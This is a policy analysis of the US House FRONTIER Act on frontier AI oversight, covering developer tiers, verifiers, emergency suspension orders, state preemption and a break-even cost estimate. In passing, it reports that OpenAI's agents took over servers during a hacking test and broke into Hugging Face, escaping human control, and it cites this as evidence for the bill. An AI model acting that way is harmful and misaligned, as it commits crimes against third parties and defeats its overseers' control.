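The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
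| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

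The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. The verification organization, or verifier, judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." It would also stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets.

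### Which of the listed dangers have evidence

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

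The evidence is strongest for autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, because OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) says the agents' conduct would have amounted to a string of white-collar felonies for a human. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited the incident in the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had released their first draft a month before the break-in, so they did not design the system around one frightening event. The incident is evidence that agents can behave this way, but it isn't evidence of harm on the scale in the definition.

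The risk from each type of weapon needs its own evidence. Models do well on computer-based biology tests, but the trial with 153 novices left it uncertain how much they help in practice. Those results are weak evidence about nuclear or radiological weapons, for which materials and equipment may be the main obstacle. The concern that an AI acting alone could commit murder or assault rests on a plausible argument.

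This evidence is enough for reporting and audits, and for temporary suspensions when the danger resembles what happened in July. A suspension based on a biological threat would need evidence about the particular model.

The definition handles marginal risk fairly well. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model), so a developer can't use this exclusion to excuse a dangerous answer just because a rival's chatbot gives the same one. But the clause on weapons covers only help that "is not publicly available," and a lawyer could argue that a rival's chatbot makes that help publicly available. Congress should make both provisions compare a model's help with what people can get from sources other than foundation models.

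### Whether the threshold reaches the risk

Four invented companies illustrated the choice between regulating models and regulating companies. This bill puts the established lab in the top tier. The well-funded startup, which has $50 million in annual revenue, is in the middle tier if it earned anything in the previous two years. The large firm that links many small models spends $3 billion a year on research but is exempt because no single model passes 10²⁶ operations. The small firm that trains its model on a stronger model's answers is also exempt.

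The bill uses spending only to sort developers that have already passed the compute threshold, so it loses the main advantage of a spending test. The revenue test creates another gap, because a lab that spent $15 billion on research but had not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or verifier.

Officials also couldn't correct a threshold that proved too high. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them, so only Congress could lower one. In the review, the Under Secretary must consider progress in algorithms, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold because it generally lets developers build more capable models with less computing.

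Coverage of internal use is much better. The bill's rules on incident reports, verification and emergency orders also apply to models that a company uses internally. If the server takeover that OpenAI found on July 5 counted as a "loss of control," a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill does not define the term, and OpenAI could have argued that hacking during a hacking test did not qualify. The bill should include a definition that mentions agents that break out of a test environment.

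### Whether the verifiers would be available and independent

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the independent verification model, makes the best case for this part of the bill. Fathom (2026) argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write a testing method into law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the license of any verifier whose work failed in practice.

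This argument depends on competition, but Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor, says the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies." A handful of customers can't support many verifiers, and a verifier with two clients would lose half its business if one left. If only one or two organizations qualified, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke a license, because the developers would have nobody to hire.

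Qualifying for a license could be difficult. An applicant has to be independent of the AI industry, although much of the relevant expertise is inside it. The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. Nobody can ensure this with current tests, so officials would have to interpret the requirement generously or license very few organizations.

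Developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first one is licensed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for approving a verifier. Verification could therefore start as late as 18 months after the law passed even if everything went to plan, and later if the first approval were slow. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of verifiers and their capacity, which would at least expose a shortage.

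Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) of a threat to auditors' independence: auditors paid by developers will compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He was discussing Illinois's law and the June draft, and argued that federal rules on conflicts of interest could prevent this. The introduced bill keeps the power to write such rules. It also forbids developers to make the yearly auditor's pay depend on the result, but it has no equivalent ban for verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to add one.

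The bill removes one of the usual incentives for verifiers to work carefully. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion because a verifier was careless could not sue it. Supporters could reply that few organizations would accept unlimited liability for a catastrophe. Allowing suits for gross negligence but capping the damages would address that concern and still give verifiers a financial reason to be careful.

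A verifier loses its license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers some incentive to be thorough, but also a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable defect, which could make the serious ones hard to spot.

Verifiers would have good access to the companies' records, staff and systems. They could demand access to a model if they reasonably needed it for the assessment, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could not run the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

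### What happens after a bad report

Suppose a verifier finds that a developer's test environment is unsafe and recommends rebuilding it. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion on that response. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings that includes the verifier's opinion. If it skips these steps, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But it may be able to comply without rebuilding the environment, by telling the verifier that it will not do so and then passing on the verifier's objection to the Under Secretary.

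Bullock made the same criticism of the June draft, and the introduced bill still lacks an explicit duty to carry out the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary might create that duty by requiring every safety framework to include it, since developers must follow their frameworks. Bullock warned that courts have been skeptical of agencies that stretch their powers this way. Fathom, which supports the bill, also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

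This is the weakest part of the case that the bill would make models safer. State laws already require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, so most of the added safety has to come from verification and emergency powers. Better disclosure could also help a little. Bullock points out that xAI satisfies California's law with a brief, general safety framework, and the bill would let the Under Secretary demand more detail.

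### A standard that large benefits can satisfy

Verifiers would judge safeguards by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This standard allows some danger when the technology is useful enough to justify it. It also avoids the problems with requiring companies to reduce every risk as far as possible.

But the standard compares a model's benefits with its risks, when it should compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a new model has $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. Better isolation would cost $50 million and halve the chance of disaster, preventing $5 billion in expected harm. The benefits outweigh the risk with or without the isolation, so the developer can meet the standard without it.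 The standard therefore allows a developer to leave a large risk in place, even if it would be cheap to remove, as long as the benefits are larger, and it requires fewer precautions for more useful models.

The standard also uses a misleading baseline. If an older, much safer model already provides $42 billion of those benefits, the new model adds only $8 billion. The bill's standard would allow the new model's release with or without the isolation, even though, compared with keeping the old model, release without it leaves society $2 billion worse off and release with it leaves society almost $3 billion better off.

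Congress could fix both problems by requiring a developer to take every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and by counting only the benefits a model adds to those of existing models. Verifiers would still struggle to estimate the probabilities, but they would be estimating the right quantities. For proven precautions such as isolating dangerous tests, the Under Secretary could set a fixed requirement and avoid the estimates.

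Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that developers would do this weighing themselves. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to release risky systems. ARI is right that the developer decides first, since the bill doesn't require anyone's permission before release. For the largest companies, though, a verifier would review the safeguards, and the Secretary could stop a model in an emergency. The developer would have the most influence over the estimate of benefits, because it knows its customers and sales plans better than any outsider.

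### A break-even estimate

The figures below are invented, because no published estimate of the bill's total cost would settle the matter. They assume five very large developers and five large ones, and count only costs beyond what companies would pay anyway.

| Cost | Assumption | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | $20 million for each of five developers | $100 million |
| Frameworks, audits and reports | $2.5 million for each of ten developers | $25 million |
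| Commerce Department staff and testing | | $50 million |
| Later releases | One week a year for each of five developers, at $25 million a week | $125 million |
| Mistaken emergency orders | A 5% chance each year of a 40-day suspension that costs $50 million a day | $100 million |
| **Total** | | **$400 million** |

Compliance work is less than a third of the total cost. Delays and mistaken suspensions cost more, although the bill doesn't require a delay and officials might never suspend anything by mistake.

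To justify costing $400 million a year, the bill would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. For a disaster that barely met the bill's definition, with 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, the chance would have to fall by about 24 percentage points. As with the earlier invented rule, the case for the bill depends on much larger disasters.

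The next step is to estimate how much of the risk the bill would remove. Suppose it covers developers responsible for 70% of the risk, and those that comply account for 90% of that share. Suppose also that the bill changes the conduct behind 40% of the compliant developers' risk, that the new conduct prevents half of that harm, and that displacement cancels a tenth of the gain. The bill then removes about 11% of the total risk, and it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster without the bill is at least one in 280.

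A clear duty to fix serious defects might raise the share of harm prevented from 50% to 80%. The bill would then remove about 18% of the risk. If the fixes added little to the cost, the starting risk needed to justify the bill would fall to roughly one in 450. This amendment could matter more than any likely dispute over paperwork.

Bullock identifies a benefit that these figures omit. He expects that the federal government may soon have to regulate AI much more closely, and argues that it can't build the expertise to do so in days or months. An office that learned from routine reports would make a later emergency less dangerous. But H.R. 9925 authorizes no money for its new office, while the June draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's model-testing center. The bill does let the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of the registration system.

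### Who carries the duties and who loses state protection

Most startups would have no duties under the bill, as Franklin claims. The heaviest costs would fall on companies that can afford them, and the middle tier would cover some heavily funded companies whose revenue is below the states' $500 million threshold.

Startups that adapt someone else's model have reason to worry, because the bill counts the computing used in the original training run as well as in any later changes, and doesn't clearly separate a startup's own computing from the original developer's. A company that slightly modified a very large open-weight model could fall into the lowest tier and face penalties of up to $1 million a day for a missed report. Adding one sentence that limits the count to the company's own computing would solve this, but it would also exempt a company that made someone else's model more dangerous.

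People in California, New York and Illinois would lose some state protections but gain some federal ones. Companies would have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's law, and yearly audits would be required in every state. State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident reports and could sue developers that violated the federal rules. People in the other 47 states would get protections that their own legislatures have not passed.

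The larger loss is states' power to adopt stricter rules later. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, who responded to the June draft by calling any attempt to tie states' hands unacceptable. Obernolte and Trahan argue that companies need a single national standard, and another sponsor, Scott Peters, warns of a "fifty-state patchwork." The patchwork is still small because the three state laws are so similar, but it could grow.

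The introduced bill restricts states less broadly than the June draft, but for longer. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), the draft would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said this would have included California's rules on disclosing training data, Saxena reports. Those rules would probably survive the introduced bill, which restricts state law on only three subjects, mostly tied to catastrophic risk. But the new limits have no expiry date.

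Bullock thought the draft's override of state law made it harmful on balance, but said it would be reasonable to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The new version comes close to that exchange, with two exceptions. The first is that its clause overriding state rules on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any AI model, not only frontier models. A state might be unable to require the developer of a hospital's diagnostic software to report dangerous failures, even though the federal law would not require those reports. ARI raised a similar concern about patients and consumers.

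The other exception is timing. The limits on state law would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and verification would take longer. ARI thinks the verification market will take years to set up. Trahan and Obernolte could keep each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect. They should also delete the word "new" from the ban on "new substantive obligations," because it lets a state argue that its existing law is unaffected, which is the opposite of what the sponsors intend.

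### Contesting an emergency order

Section 8 of the U.S. House bill would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had when the Commerce Department cut off its models in June. The Secretary can issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding on current facts each time.

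| Part of contestability | The developer | Customers and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Before a provisional order, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time | None |
| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then a full written finding | Published final orders, with redactions |
| Evidence | All the information the Secretary relied on | None beyond what the Secretary publishes |
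| Hearing | A decision within 30 days of applying | None |
| Independent reviewer | A federal court in Washington, D.C., after a final order | The bill does not specify |
| Deadline | The order expires, and the Secretary must answer a request to end it within 14 days | The order expires, but they have no right to request an earlier end |
| Remedy | The Secretary or a court can end or narrow the order | No right to compensation |

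The Secretary has to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, but the bill never defines "adequate," and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. A judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so no one independent of the Secretary decides whether the Secretary was right about the danger.

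Developers would also wait too long for a judge. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to decide. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, which could take 45 days. At $50 million a day, a mistaken suspension would cost $2.25 billion by then. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire and never issued a final one, no court could review the evidence. Under this bill, the 18-day order against Anthropic could have begun and ended without a judge examining the technical dispute.

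Supporters can reply that judges shouldn't interrupt an emergency response, and that the Secretary can't repeat a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. Those are good reasons to let an order take effect immediately, but not to make a judge wait six weeks to review it. A preliminary review within five days would leave the suspension in place while a judge checked that it had a factual basis.

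The definition of "imminent" is also too broad. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of harm. A model could therefore meet the definition today even if nobody expected an attack for years. The test for emergency orders also leaves out a model's benefits, so the Secretary could suspend a model that a verifier had just found acceptable. A better definition would cover only cases where serious harm could happen before ordinary procedures had time to prevent it.

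Section 8 would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any order that bypassed it. This would make another order like the one in June harder to issue, but perhaps not impossible, because Commerce could cite a different ground, such as the risk that foreign military agencies would use the model.

### Challenges by anyone else

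Only the developer can demand the administrative hearing or apply to end an order. The bill doesn't specify who may ask a court to review a final order. A customer whose business depended on the model could try to sue under general administrative law, but would first have to convince the court that it was entitled to bring the case. The customer could not challenge the evidence for a provisional order until there was a final order.

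Companies that help the developer are in a worse position than its customers. An order also binds anyone who knows about it and works with the developer on the suspended activity, which could include a cloud company that hosts the model. That company could face penalties of $10 million a day, yet it has no right to a hearing. If the government sued to enforce a final order, the company couldn't argue in its defense that the order was invalid.

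People who think the Secretary should have acted have even less recourse. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to act, reply or publish a reason for refusing. The bill provides no way to challenge that refusal, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* would make a lawsuit difficult. Much would therefore depend on who held the office, and Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

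State attorneys general could sue to enforce the reporting and verification rules, but they couldn't order a suspension. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents confidentially, though the Under Secretary would only be required to review reports from developers. ARI complains that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. An employee could report an incident through the public channel, but the bill wouldn't protect them from retaliation by their employer.

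A modest amendment would require the Secretary to answer every verifier's warning in writing within three days and send the answer to Congress. Customers and hosting companies should also be able to submit evidence at the hearing. Neither change would let outsiders block an urgent order.

### The rewrite of November 2026

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was reworking the bill, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, December 1, 2026). She might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in January, so sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill.

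The rewrite would reportedly widen the duty to report incidents and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also reportedly require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build new models largely without people, and to submit that work to audits.

The first change would mostly resolve the objection about state protections, since states could still go further. It would also weaken the promise of one national standard, and courts might have to decide which law is stricter when a state requires faster reports but fewer audits. Broader incident reporting could capture near misses like the one OpenAI found on July 5. The new audits would focus on work inside the companies, where the public has the least information. Lau and colleagues relay nothing about the benefit-risk standard, the missing duty to fix defects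 or the wait for a judge.

### Findings on the July text

| Criterion | Finding | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good for autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, though not yet at catastrophic scale. Weaker for weapons. | Repeated trials showing that current models give novices substantial help, or almost none |
| Effect on the risk | Probably modest. The bill would reveal more defects than it could force companies to fix. | A binding duty to fix defects, several qualified verifiers within a year of the licensing rules, or evidence that dangerous models fall below the threshold |
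| Total costs and benefits | Worthwhile on the assumptions above if the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is at least one in 280. The benefit-risk standard needs rewriting. | Actual prices for verification, the length of release delays, or better estimates of how much verification reduces accidents |
| Distribution | Fair to most startups. States lose the power to go further, possibly before federal protection is ready. | A final text that keeps stricter state laws, or court rulings on companies that adapt other developers' models |
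| Contestability | Much better for developers than the June order, but court review comes too late. Very weak for everyone else. | Early court review, a hearing officer independent of the Secretary, or a court ruling that customers can sue |
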